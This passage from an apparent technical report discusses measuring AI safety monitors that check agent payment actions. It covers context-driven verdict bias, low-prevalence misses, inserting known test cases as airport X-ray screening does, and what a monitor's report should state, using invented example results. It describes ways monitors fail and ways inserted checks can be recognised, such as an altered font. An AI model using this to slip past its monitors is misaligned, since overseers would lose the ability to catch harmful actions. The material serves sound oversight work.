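A monitor that keeps earlier verdicts in its context may be influenced by them. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes two such effects in text models. Temkit found that 12 models judged the same item differently depending on whether earlier turns of the conversation were positive or negative, mostly when they were uncertain about the item. Chen and colleagues found that models gave a document a lower relevance score if they had just judged highly relevant ones. A long run of safe verdicts might therefore make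 a monitor more likely to approve the next page, or it might make a slightly odd page stand out by contrast.

An operator could test whether recall falls as unsafe pages become rarer by placing the same matched pairs in sequences where 50%, 10% or 1% of the pages are unsafe, once with the monitor's earlier verdicts in the context and once without. If recall falls only when the earlier verdicts are in the context, checking each page in a separate request would be a simple remedy.

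### Inserting known cases into live use

Airports have long had to measure how well security officers find threats that rarely appear. Many use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the system records whether the officer finds the threat. At many airports, EU rules require officers who find too few of these threats to retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. At the airport in the study, officers found 88% of the inserted threats on average.

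An operator could do the same with a monitor. Software would copy some live payment pages, change one digit or tick one box in each copy, and send the copies to the monitor without connecting them to a real payment. Because the operator knows the right answer for each copy, it can count every miss. A sudden drop in recall could also indicate that a provider had changed the model or the way it resizes images.

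The value of the result depends on how closely the inserted cases resemble real ones. When 51 officers rated a sample of 600 inserted images, they judged that 34% contained a visible artefact or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Officers who learn to recognise the insertions could score well without being equally good at finding real threats. Likewise, if the software draws the altered digit in a slightly different font, the monitor may react to the font rather than to the changed digit.

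Known cases could also go into the human reviewers' queue, where they might improve performance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a target in 10% of the ordinary displays. The students found a larger share of the rare targets when 50 displays with known targets, each followed by feedback, were added to 250 ordinary ones, and false alarms stayed rare.

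In a second experiment with two kinds of target, however, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind appeared in the added displays. If the only inserted errors are amounts with an extra zero, reviewers may therefore get no better at noticing a wrong payee.

Other evidence on people is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

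### What a monitor's report should state

A reader can judge a claim about a monitor only if the report gives the conditions behind it. The table lists a proposed minimum set of these conditions, using invented results for the payment page as an example.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and evidence | Checks each payment before the click; receives the instruction, action history and screenshot, but no page structure |
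| Version | Exact model version, full instructions, reasoning setting and test date |
| Image settings | Screenshots of 1920 × 1080 pixels, sent at full size, without crops |
| Recall by type and size of detail | Extra zero, 0.6 tokens wide: 91 of 100; tick in the "save as default" box, 0.6 tokens wide: 33 of 100 |
| False alarms | 4 of 400 correct pages, or 1% (95% interval 0.3% to 2.5%) |
| Independence | 100 page designs, each used once per type of detail; none used to write the instructions |
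| Expected precision | About 0.3% for the ticked box, if one payment in 10,000 has that fault |
| Untested conditions | Smaller details, dark mode, other languages, remote desktops, recurring payments |

These results would support the claim that this version flagged about a third of the pages with an unwanted tick of that size. The average of the two recall figures is 62%, but this would not justify saying that the monitor "catches 62% of payment errors", because nobody has measured how often each error occurs in real payments.

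The claim also applies only to the monitor as tested. A provider can change the model behind a name or the default image size, and an operator can add a sentence to the instructions. Any of these changes could affect recall on small details while barely changing the overall score, so the operator should rerun the small-detail tests after each one. If a person reviews the flags, the report should also give the number of correctly flagged actions that the reviewer stopped, because a flag the reviewer dismisses doesn't prevent the action.
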